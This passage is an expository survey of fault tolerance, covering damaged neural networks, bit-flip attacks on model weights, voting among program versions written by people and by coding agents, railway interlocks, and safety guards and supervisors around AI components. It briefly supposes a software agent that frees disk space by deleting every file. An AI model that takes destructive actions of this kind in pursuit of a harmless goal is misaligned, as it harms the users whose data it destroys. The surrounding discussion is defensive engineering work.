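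Tolerance of this kind would require no added resources. To make an ordinary computer survive a broken part, engineers have to add spare hardware, extra software or extra time. Without these additions, they could build a simpler machine that does the same job. Protzel, Palumbo and Arras (1989) observed in *Fault-Tolerance of a Neural Network Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem* that a neural network seems to have no such simpler version, and that the cause and degree of its tolerance were basically unknown.

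### Breaking one part at a time

Measuring tolerance requires a fault model, a list of the ways parts may break. The usual model for neural networks covers three kinds of fault. A unit's output may stick at its lowest or highest value, which is 0 or 1 in the leak detector. A connection may be lost, which has the same effect as a weight of zero. A weight may also stick at some other value, in the worst case the largest the hardware can hold.

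The experimenter then injects faults, usually in a simulation. After training the network and measuring its accuracy, the experimenter breaks one part, measures the accuracy again, repairs the part and goes on to the next. There are too many combinations of several faults to try them all, so the experimenter breaks parts at random and averages the accuracy over many runs.

The leak detector is small enough to do this by hand. For an engine with a rescaled temperature of 0.9 and a pressure of 0.2, the intact network outputs 0.75, which counts as a leak because it is above 0.5.

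| Injected fault | Output | Reports the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit stuck at 0 | 0.19 | no |
| First hidden unit stuck at 1 | 0.82 | yes |
| Second hidden unit stuck at 0 | 0.83 | yes |
| Second hidden unit stuck at 1 | 0.40 | no |
| Connection from temperature to first unit lost | 0.26 | no |
| Connection from pressure to first unit lost | 0.79 | yes |
| Connection from temperature to second unit lost | 0.57 | yes |
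| Connection from pressure to second unit lost | 0.78 | yes |

Losing the connection from a hidden unit to the output has the same effect as the unit being stuck at 0, which adds one more miss and one more harmless fault. The network therefore survives six of these ten faults, so whether it degrades gracefully depends on which fault occurs.

One engine is also not enough to judge a fault by. With the first hidden unit stuck at 1, the network still reports this leak. But for a healthy engine with a temperature of 0.5 and a pressure of 0.6, the same fault raises the output from 0.14 to 0.65, which causes a false alarm.

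Results can even reverse when the fault model changes. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a type of network in which each input switches on several neighbouring cells and the output is the sum of their weights. Switching on more cells per input makes the network generalise more from one input to its neighbours. Carter and colleagues found that greater generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum.

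An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 1. Losing one cell leaves 0.75 if four cells share the output equally, and 0.9 if ten do. If one weight instead sticks at 2, the output becomes 2.75 with four cells and 2.9 with ten, and the bad weight spoils the output for ten neighbouring inputs rather than four.

*Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* reports a similar dependence in networks that recall a whole stored pattern from a damaged one. It concludes that these networks are not inherently fault tolerant, and that their tolerance is very sensitive to the assumed fault model and to what they have stored.

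### A network that plans a round trip

The best-known evidence for natural tolerance came from a network that does not learn. Protzel and colleagues used it to look for a short round trip through $n$ cities, using a modified version of a method that John Hopfield and David Tank published in 1985. The network has $n^2$ units in a square grid, with a row for each city and a column for each position on the trip. If the unit in row X and column 3 is on, city X is the third stop. The units act on one another until their outputs settle, and a valid trip has exactly one unit on in each row and column.

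Because some maps are harder than others, Protzel and colleagues scored a tour of length $l$ by comparing it with the best known tour and with the average random one:

$$q=\frac{l_{\text{avg}}-l}{l_{\text{avg}}-l_{\text{opt}}}$$

The best tour scores 1 and an average random tour scores 0. Without faults, the network's average score was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every problem size from 10 to 100 cities.

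Protzel and colleagues then took five maps each of 10, 20 and 30 cities, started the network from five random states on each map, and injected up to 13 faults. Amplifiers stuck at 0 did almost no harm, and some tours got shorter. Amplifiers stuck at 1 did little harm when they were few relative to the number of cities. Only three of more than 4,000 runs ended without a valid tour. The results looked so odd that the researchers used a second simulator to check that the first was not faulty.

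They thought the tolerance probably came from the way the grid represents a tour. A round trip through ten cities can start at any city and go in either direction, so 20 patterns of units represent the same tour. A unit stuck at 0 rules out only two of them, and a unit stuck at 1 rules out 18 but leaves two that still represent the best tour. Real damage starts with the second unit stuck at 1, because two such units fix how many stops lie between two cities, and ten would fix the whole tour.

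These results are limited because Protzel and colleagues never put two faults in the same row or column. Two units stuck at 1 there would make every tour invalid, which, as they acknowledge, is the only dominant way for the network to fail. If faults landed at random, two faults in the 10-city network would share a row or column 18% of the time. In the 30-city network, the chance that at least two faults would do so is about one half with five faults and 99.8% with 13. For units stuck at 1, the figure of three invalid tours therefore applies only to a very unlikely placement of faults.

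The group later extended the work to other problems. In *Performance and fault-tolerance of neural networks for optimization* (1993), Protzel, Palumbo and Arras injected up to 13 faults into networks of up to 900 units. They also considered using such a network for the critical job of allocating tasks among the processors of a distributed computer while the computer reconfigures itself. Optimisation tolerates small errors better than diagnosis does, because a tour slightly longer than the best one is still useful.

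### Networks that learned their weights

Results for trained networks were less encouraging. In *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1993) damaged networks trained on a pattern-recognition task. All the multilayer perceptrons they tested, which are feedforward networks with at least one hidden layer, tolerated damage considerably better than a network with no hidden layer. Adding more hidden units did not help further, contrary to Emmerson and Damper's expectations, and surplus units even seemed to be a liability.

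When a task required an accurate numerical output, losing a single weight could ruin everything a multilayer perceptron had learned. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* reports a marked difference in fault tolerance between multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function networks, whose hidden units each respond only to inputs near one point. The training algorithm and even the random starting weights also affected tolerance. According to *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks*, networks that behave identically while intact can differ significantly in how well they survive hardware faults. Testing on held-out data cannot reveal that difference, because the tests run on working hardware.

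This is because training minimises an error $E$ that measures only how well the intact network fits the examples. If one hidden unit can do a job alone, sharing it among three does not reduce $E$, however many units are idle. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994) noted in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* that backpropagation, the standard training method, is not designed to produce fault-tolerant networks.

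In his doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks: are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?* (1992), George Bolt concluded that the architecture has the potential for fault tolerance but that the training algorithms of the time did not exploit it. Tolerance depended largely on whether a network stored information evenly. If it did not, a single critical fault could make the network fail for a whole region of inputs.

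The evidence seems to show that a neural network with spare hidden units can be made to tolerate faults, but that its designers have to build in that tolerance deliberately.

### Training with the faults included

In 1990, Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay, at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a method that disabled hidden units at random during training, so that the learning algorithm had to find weights that worked without them.

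A later experiment tested the idea on encoders, networks with eight inputs, 30 hidden units and eight outputs. One input is on at a time, and the network has to switch on the matching output. The experimenters trained four encoders, with hidden units that misfired with probability 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. When they later made the units misfire at various rates, the encoders trained with more faults did better. One explanation comes from coding theory, if the pattern of hidden units is treated as a code word for the input. A single misfire can turn one code word into another if the two differ in only one unit, but if they differ in five, the correct one is still closer after any two misfires.

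*Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* found that the method dramatically improved radial basis function networks but helped multilayer perceptrons only marginally. Two decades later, the same manipulation became a standard way to keep networks from fitting their training examples too closely. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 as dropout, which turns off randomly chosen hidden units during training.

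Alan Murray and Peter Edwards, in *Enhanced MLP Performance and Fault Tolerance Resulting from Synaptic Weight Noise During Training* (1994), disturbed the weights instead of the units. Suppose that for each example the training program multiplies every weight $w$ by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random with mean 0 and a small variance $s^2$. The average error is then approximately

$$\tfrac12(y-t)^2+\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_w w^2\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}\Big)^2+\frac{s^2}{2}(y-t)\sum_w w^2\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial w^2}.$$

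The last term fades as the output $y$ approaches the target $t$, but the middle one remains. Losing a connection changes its weight by $-w$ and therefore the output by roughly $-w\,\partial y/\partial w$. The middle term adds up the squares of these changes, so training with noise penalises every connection whose loss would greatly change the output. For the leak detector's output weight of 3, the estimated fall in output is 0.48 and the actual fall is 0.56. Murray and Edwards confirmed the predicted benefits in simulations of two classification problems. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* reports that noise on the weights was effective only in some circumstances.

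Chalapathy Neti, Michael Schneider and Eric Young wanted a guarantee. In *Maximally Fault Tolerant Neural Networks* (1992) they made tolerance a constraint on training. If $E_j$ is the error of the network without hidden unit $j$, the task is to

$$\text{minimise } E\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_j-E\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every hidden unit } j.$$

For a network with 50 hidden units, the optimiser has to keep track of 51 networks. Neti and colleagues applied this method to a model of how the auditory system locates sounds from the way the outer ear filters them. They found networks in which the loss of any unit mattered about equally, and these also did better on new data than networks trained in the ordinary way. Their guarantee covers the loss of units, and it holds for the examples in $E$.

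Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, pointed out that a hidden unit can do much more damage when a fault drives its output to the supply voltage than when it goes silent. They proposed using many more hidden units and limiting each one's largest possible contribution to a small fraction of the output.

### Copying hidden units

Copying hidden units limits the influence of each one without retraining. An engineer replaces each hidden unit with $k$ identical copies and divides the outgoing weights by $k$. The intact network computes the same function as before, but each copy has only $1/k$ of the original unit's influence.

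How many copies are enough? The output unit classifies an input by whether its weighted sum is above or below 0, and the distance from 0 is the decision margin. Suppose that the smallest margin over all the examples is 0.5 and the largest outgoing weight is 3. Hidden outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a stuck copy can shift the sum by at most $3/k$. To leave every classification unchanged, the shift has to be smaller than the margin:

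$$\frac{3}{k}<0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k>6.$$

Six copies could leave the sum exactly on the boundary, so the engineer needs seven. The leak detector would grow from two hidden units to 14, and from nine weights and constants to 57.

These seven copies protect only against stuck hidden units. If an outgoing weight that should be 3/7 sticks at 3, the sum can shift by 2.6, about five times the margin, so the hardware would have to make such values impossible. Even if no outgoing weight can exceed $3/k$ in size, a weight that should be at the positive limit may stick at the negative limit. This would shift the sum by $6/k$ and raise the requirement to 13 copies. No number of copies can protect against a broken output unit.

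The conventional alternative is triplication, in which three complete copies of the network process the same input and a voter takes the majority answer. Here this takes only 27 weights and constants, plus the voter. It also tolerates any fault confined to one copy, including a broken output unit or a weight stuck at a very large value, and requires no margin calculation.

Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren compared the two approaches in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995). They proved that no feedforward network can tolerate every possible single fault with less than threefold redundancy, whatever its shape or activation function. Copying hidden units usually required far more redundancy. They concluded that triplication with a majority vote is the best way to get complete tolerance in most networks.

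They also found, in support of the optimists, that their networks already tolerated a good share of single faults and degraded gracefully without any added redundancy. The first extra copy of the hidden units brought the largest improvement. A designer who can accept a few critical parts may therefore want only one extra copy, but one who cannot should triplicate. Triplication works equally well for any other kind of computer, so the usual argument for neural networks as fault-tolerant hardware is much weaker when it is needed.

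If three copies vote and each fails during a mission with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, or 0.03% when $p$ is 1%. But Stengel's survey of failure-tolerant control systems, *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control*, lists several complications of triplication. Having three times as many parts makes it more likely that one will break, so the system needs more repairs. The same damage may hit all the copies if they sit close together, and a fault in the voter can be catastrophic. For controllers whose outputs are numbers, Stengel describes selecting the middle of the three values, so that a single wild value never reaches the controls.

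A voter also lets engineers see which copy to replace, because the faulty one disagrees with the other two. Copied hidden units absorb the first fault without any visible sign, so it may remain in the network until a second fault uses up the rest of the margin.

### Intact hardware and the wrong function

Everything so far concerns parts that break in a network that already has the right weights. Stengel distinguished broken components from improper design and treated the latter as a separate subject. Carter and colleagues restricted the term "fault tolerance" to disturbances in a network's parameters or structure. Someone who reads that neural networks are fault tolerant could easily miss these restrictions.

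Before Protzel and colleagues modified Hopfield and Tank's method, they ran the original equations with no faults injected. Only 15% of the 10-city runs, 2% of the 30-city runs and none of the 50-city runs ended in a valid tour. Every simulated amplifier worked perfectly, so the fault lay in the equations. They removed it by adding a term that discourages a second active unit in any row or column. Spare amplifiers would only have made the network follow the original equations more dependably, and it would still have produced invalid tours.

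Suppose the leak detector was trained on too few cold flights and calls a cold, leaking engine healthy. Voting among three copies of the network will not catch this error, just as it would not catch the mistyped temperature limit in the warning-lamp program. Training with faults does not help either, because it teaches the network to reproduce the answers in its examples despite damage, and too few of those examples are cold flights. Voting among separately trained networks is an attempt to deal with this problem, and it is more like using diverse versions of a program than adding spare hardware.

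### One bit in a large model

Research on fault tolerance in neural networks declined as the networks moved onto ordinary digital computers. According to *FTSET*, which describes a software tool for measuring this tolerance, neural network researchers discussed it until 1994 and then mostly ignored it. Interest returned with plans to use networks in space and in medical devices built from extremely small components.

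In a digital computer the typical fault is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Radiation or a defective chip can cause one. The damage depends on which bit flips. In half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.02 becomes about 0.01999 if its last bit flips, which is harmless. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, the weight becomes 1,311, which is a new form of the 1989 fault in which a weight is stuck at its maximum.

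*Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Harsh Computing Environments* compared three image classifiers under memory errors and found ResNet50 and InceptionV3 more robust than VGG16. It concludes from estimated error rates that these two could survive in low Earth orbit on commercial memory with only software error correction. The result is reassuring for random errors, provided the software correction works.

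Targeted errors, however, can ruin a network's accuracy. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Flipping one bit in the exponent of one weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let the hardware locate and repair a single flip, protects against this attack.

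Large language models can have critical parts too. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting just one of a model's roughly seven billion weights to zero left it unable to produce meaningful text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. Phatak and Koren had found that testing a small random sample of connections gives a good estimate of the share of faults a network survives. Such a sample would probably make this model look extremely fault-tolerant, because a random 1% of the weights has a 99% chance of missing the critical one.

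The conclusions of the 1990s therefore hold for these models, and the contrast between harmless and fatal faults has become sharper. Most single faults have no noticeable effect, but a very few are fatal, and ordinary training does not prevent those. Operators mostly rely on conventional redundancy in the form of error-correcting memory and hardware checks.

Memory protection does not catch silent data corruption, in which a defective processor gets arithmetic wrong without warning. In a 2024 report, Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 graphics processors, to this cause. That count excludes any corruption that went unnoticed.

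Jeffrey Ma and colleagues measured the effects in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). They ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service for such errors. They made the computation fully repeatable so that any difference had to come from the hardware. The disturbances to individual calculations were mostly small, but some training runs ended with different weights from the healthy ones, and some showed sudden jumps in the training error. Carter and colleagues had separated faults that occur after learning from faults present during it. Faults of the second kind can affect what the network learns. An operator can replace the defective processor after training, but error-correcting memory will still preserve the weights that the processor helped to produce.

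## Diverse versions and independent safety checks

Engineers have two main ways of tolerating design mistakes. They can have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote, or they can add a simpler component that checks each output before it takes effect. Railways were using both methods by the end of the 1980s, and researchers were about to try voting with neural networks as well.

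### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed voting among versions, which they called N-version programming. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. If three versions did so, and each failed on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that each version would then need less testing, and someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

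John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, because people who work alone on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports their 1984 test, in which 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. All the versions then ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

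The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two inputs eight did. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independence gives the probability of two or more failures on one input as

$$P_{\text{more}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

If the versions failed independently, their measured failure rates would lead to more than one version failing on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number is 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

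Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers only to limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by less than two millionths, although one angle is twice the other. In another case, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. The faults didn't come from a shared classroom either, since every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

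Voting still helped. Calculations from the published counts, covering every possible group of three versions, show that the average group would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for the average single version. This is a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. The 19-fold figure somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad version accounts for half of all the failures, and voting easily masks these. The median version failed on only 97 inputs.

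Avižienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They blamed a casual programming process and said that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates had been published. NASA had also repeated the test on 20 versions, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and again found that failures were not independent. The reply is convincing on the factual question of independence, since none of the critics had tested it statistically.

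One of the objections does matter for design. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions agree on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Sweden's railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. An aircraft's flight controls cannot safely stop in flight, but the Airbus A310 could safely disconnect its slat and flap computers because the crew had backup procedures.

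### Why separate teams fail together

A year before the journal account of the experiment appeared, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center had explained why such a result was likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the population of all programs that competent teams might write for a given specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on input $x$, which measures how difficult the input is. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ occurs in use. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability

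$$p=\sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)=E[\theta].$$

Now choose two programs independently. For a given input $x$, knowing that one of them fails reveals nothing about the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of joint failure is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance. If versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability $p^2$. The variance of difficulty is added to this, and it is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. In any real problem some inputs are harder than others, so separately written versions fail together with probability greater than $p^2$, however strictly the teams are kept apart.

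Suppose that 1% of inputs each have a 0.1 probability of making a random version fail, and that the other 99% never cause a failure. A random version then fails on a random input with probability $p=0.01\times0.1$, or one in 1,000. Two versions both fail with probability $0.01\times0.1^2$, or one in 10,000. If they failed independently, the probability would be one in a million. For three versions with majority voting, the probability of system failure is the average of $3\theta^2-2\theta^3$ over all inputs, where $\theta$ is the probability that a random version fails on a given input.

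| System | Failures per million inputs if independent | Actual failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two versions, both fail | 1 | 100 |
| Three versions, majority fails | 3 | 280 |

The gap arises because, if the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones. The chance that the second version also fails then rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

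Adding versions and taking a majority vote helps only on inputs that most programs get right. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and as more versions are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller found a possible way out. If the two teams have to use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and joint failure has the probability

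$$p_A\,p_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If two methods fail on completely different sets of inputs, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Designers have therefore required teams to use different programming languages or test procedures. Airbus did this for the flight control software of the A320.

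It is hard to find out how much such measures achieve. Estimating $\theta(x)$ would require many independently written programs for the same job, and a real project can afford only two or three. At the failure rates that aviation requires, testing the combined system directly is as impracticable as testing a single program, so the only alternative would be to assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such failure rates either.

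According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used diverse software but did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against wrong requirements. Industrial programmers have produced results similar to the students'. In an experiment run to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Littlewood and colleagues judge that diversity usually helps on average, but that the average gives no assurance about a particular pair of programs, which is what a regulator has to assess.

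### The same experiment with AI programmers

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, but that objection has largely disappeared now that AI agents can write a version in minutes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language to write programs from the 1980s specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

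Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The failures of the rest were again far from independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main shared mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

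Using different languages and vendors helped little. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages that Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest this result if the difficulty lies in the geometry. Overlapping training data may also contribute, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about voting. The average single program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three on 131, which they call the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents. Their figures support a more modest conclusion. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. The groups of three that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419, so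 voting did almost nothing to correct the mistake that programs shared. It did protect well against the one program that was much worse than the others. This is useful because a user who picks a single program cannot know in advance whether it is the bad one, but a better acceptance test might achieve the same with less effort.

### Neural networks that vote

Neural networks suit voting because training starts from random weights, so networks trained on the same examples can make different mistakes. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, tuned their networks by cross-validation, which holds back different parts of the data in turn for testing. They then showed that a group of similar networks could reduce the remaining errors. Hansen, Liisberg and Salamon (1992), in *Ensemble methods for handwritten digit recognition*, applied the method to networks that each used randomly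 chosen parts of the digit's image, and found that the group's consensus outperformed its best member.

That is a stronger result than beating the average member, which a vote can do merely by overriding a few bad networks. The size of the gain depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose three networks each misread ten digits in a set of 100. If no digit defeats more than one network, the vote gets all 100 right. If the errors are independent, the vote gets about three wrong, and if all three networks misread the same ten digits, it gets ten wrong.

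At the University of Exeter, Derek Partridge and William Yates tried to control the overlap through design. In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, Partridge and Yates (1996) assumed that no single network would be completely correct and tried to arrange the unavoidable errors to do the least damage. They trained more networks than they needed and compared three techniques for choosing a subset that worked well together. In *Use of Methodological Diversity to Improve Neural-Network Generalization*, Yates and Partridge (1996) took up Littlewood and Miller's idea of forced diversity to make the networks differ. With networks, this can mean varying the architecture, the starting weights or the training examples.

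Partridge and Yates (1995), in *Engineering reliable neural networks*, argued that voting suits neural networks better than conventional software. The difference in cost supports their argument, since another version of a flight control program needs another team, whereas another network needs only more computer time. An engineer can train 100 networks and measure which of them fail together, which would be too expensive with 100 flight control programs. But 100 networks can form 161,700 groups of three, and some of these will do well by luck, so the engineer then has to test the chosen group on examples not used to select it.

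Neural networks can also be the wrong tool. One task in this research was to decide whether the distance between two points exceeds a given length. A single line of ordinary code does this, but researchers had to generate, select and combine many networks to approach its accuracy. Networks are more useful for problems where people have examples of inputs and correct outputs but do not know the rule that connects them. Partridge and Yates call these data-defined problems in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*.

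In such problems the examples are the specification, and all the networks share it. The oil-leak detector's training data, for example, contained too few cold flights. If 90% of the possible networks trained on these data miss a leak on a cold day, a majority vote among three picked at random will miss it 97% of the time. Changing the starting weights will not help much. Adding networks trained on data from an airline that flies in colder places might help, because they would find different inputs difficult.

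### ELEKTRA's safety rules

A component that only checks outputs does not have to solve the whole problem again. A well-known example from the period is ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking system for Austrian railways. An interlocking prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points, such as two green signals for routes that cross. Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA in 1985 and gave it two differently designed channels.

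Suppose a signaller requests a route from platform 2 to the main line. The logic channel, a procedural program, works out which points to move and which signal to turn green. Each command then passes to the safety channel, a rule-based program that checks whether it is safe. One rule might forbid moving points while a train stands on them. The equipment carries out a command only if both channels agree. If a programming mistake makes the logic channel lose a train's position and command the points under it to move, the safety channel rejects the command.

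*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987), an early description of the safety channel, reports a prototype with about 100 to 200 rules in the language OPS83. The expert system checked the conventional program, a reversal of the usual worry that AI is the component in a critical system that needs checking. The task suited rules unusually well because they had to capture only a minimum competency, not an expert's judgment about the best route, and because railways had accumulated written safety rules for over a century.

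The second channel protects safety by catching design mistakes, but every disagreement between the channels stops trains. If broken hardware caused disagreements too, the railway would often come to a halt. ELEKTRA therefore also uses triplicated hardware with on-line recovery, which lets a failed copy rejoin while the others keep working (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

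The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. This shows that a national railway could build, approve and maintain a rule-based safety check, but it is much weaker evidence of how rarely the check fails. Even if all 15 systems had run for the full six years without letting a dangerous command through, they would have accumulated only about 790,000 hours of operation. That is enough to show, with 99% confidence, only that the rate of dangerous failures is below about six per million hours.

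The two channels can also fail together. If a track sensor reports an occupied section as empty, both channels may rely on the false reading. If nobody wrote a rule for some unusual arrangement of tracks, the safety channel will accept any output from the logic channel there. The mathematics of diverse versions therefore applies to checks as well. A check's value depends on how often it misses the particular mistakes that the other component makes, and its average quality is a poor guide to this.

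### Safety constraints inside a planner

The safety rules can instead go into the program that chooses the actions. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, of the University of Washington, proposed this for planners in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They worried that software agents carrying out users' requests on a computer network might do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

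A program asked to free disk space, for instance, could succeed by deleting everything. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of constraint. One lists conditions that no action may undo, such as the existence of any file without a backup. The other lists conditions that the planner may undo temporarily but must restore by the end, such as a file being uncompressed. The planner checks each action's effects against these constraints. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner looks for a different action or adds a step, such as making a backup first.

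Building constraints into the planner has an advantage over an external check. ELEKTRA's safety channel can only reject a bad command, and then someone has to find a better one. A planner with internal constraints never proposes the bad plan and continues searching for a safe one. A planner without these constraints may have one plan after another rejected by a separate checker.

Constraints inside the planner lack independence, because the same program generates the plan and enforces the constraints, using the same descriptions of what each action does. If the description of "compress" omits that the command overwrites an older file of the same name, the planner will destroy that file and find no violation. A bug in the planner's search may also disable the constraints. An external checker with its own descriptions could catch both mistakes. The two methods work well together, since internal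 constraints make rejections rare and the external checker handles cases where those constraints fail.

### When a check can be simple

The case for an independent check is strongest when the check is much simpler than the component it guards, because engineers can then test it thoroughly or prove it correct. Whether such a simple check is possible depends on the problem. For example, checking whether two chosen routes through a busy station cross is much easier than finding a route. Here, as with the balance of a loaded aircraft, engineers can define the danger using a few quantities that are easy to obtain.

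Diagnosis offers no such shortcut. Even where one exists, choosing a safe response after a check has rejected something may take skill. A railway can turn its signals red, but a car that simply stops in the fast lane of a motorway, or in a tunnel, creates a new danger.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for self-driving cars in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They did not want to rely on two complete driving systems, because both would be too complex to assure and nobody would know which to believe when they disagreed. They proposed one complex system for normal driving and a simpler supervisor that takes over if the main system fails. The supervisor only has to bring the car to a safe place, such as the side of the road, but it is still a driving system. One part detects critical errors in the main system, and another senses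 and assesses the surroundings, plans a manoeuvre and carries it out.

Their proposal extends an older design called Simplex. In Simplex, engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which a simple, well-understood controller can recover. A monitor switches to that controller before the system leaves this set. The calculation assumes a closed world, in which nothing unforeseen changes the situation. That assumption is hard to defend on a public road, where another driver may swerve.

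Perception is the hardest part. Suppose a guard must brake if the car cannot stop before the nearest obstacle. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 65 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. A few lines of code can compute this distance, and engineers can prove those lines correct. But the guard also needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it gets this from the neural network that steers the car, and the network misclassifies a white lorry as sky, the guard will not brake for the lorry, even though the code is correct.

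Giving the guard its own radar removes that dependence but not all others. If the camera and radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and all the misses occur in the 1% of conditions with very heavy rain, then each misses one obstacle in ten in that rain. Both then miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000, provided the misses are otherwise unrelated. These figures match the example with two program versions, with rain as the source of difficulty. A thermal camera might work better than the radar if its misses occurred in different weather.

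### Guarding AI components or assuring them

Rushby returned to these questions with Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, more than three decades after his report on AI software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) argues that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible and put guards around them.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that because tests alone cannot show that failures are extremely rare, engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and why it avoids each hazard. Engineers can sometimes gain this understanding of conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at the component's behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples, and its internal workings are opaque. They regard proposals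 for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would come with proofs, as speculative. If engineers cannot show that a component is free of faults, the system has to tolerate those faults.

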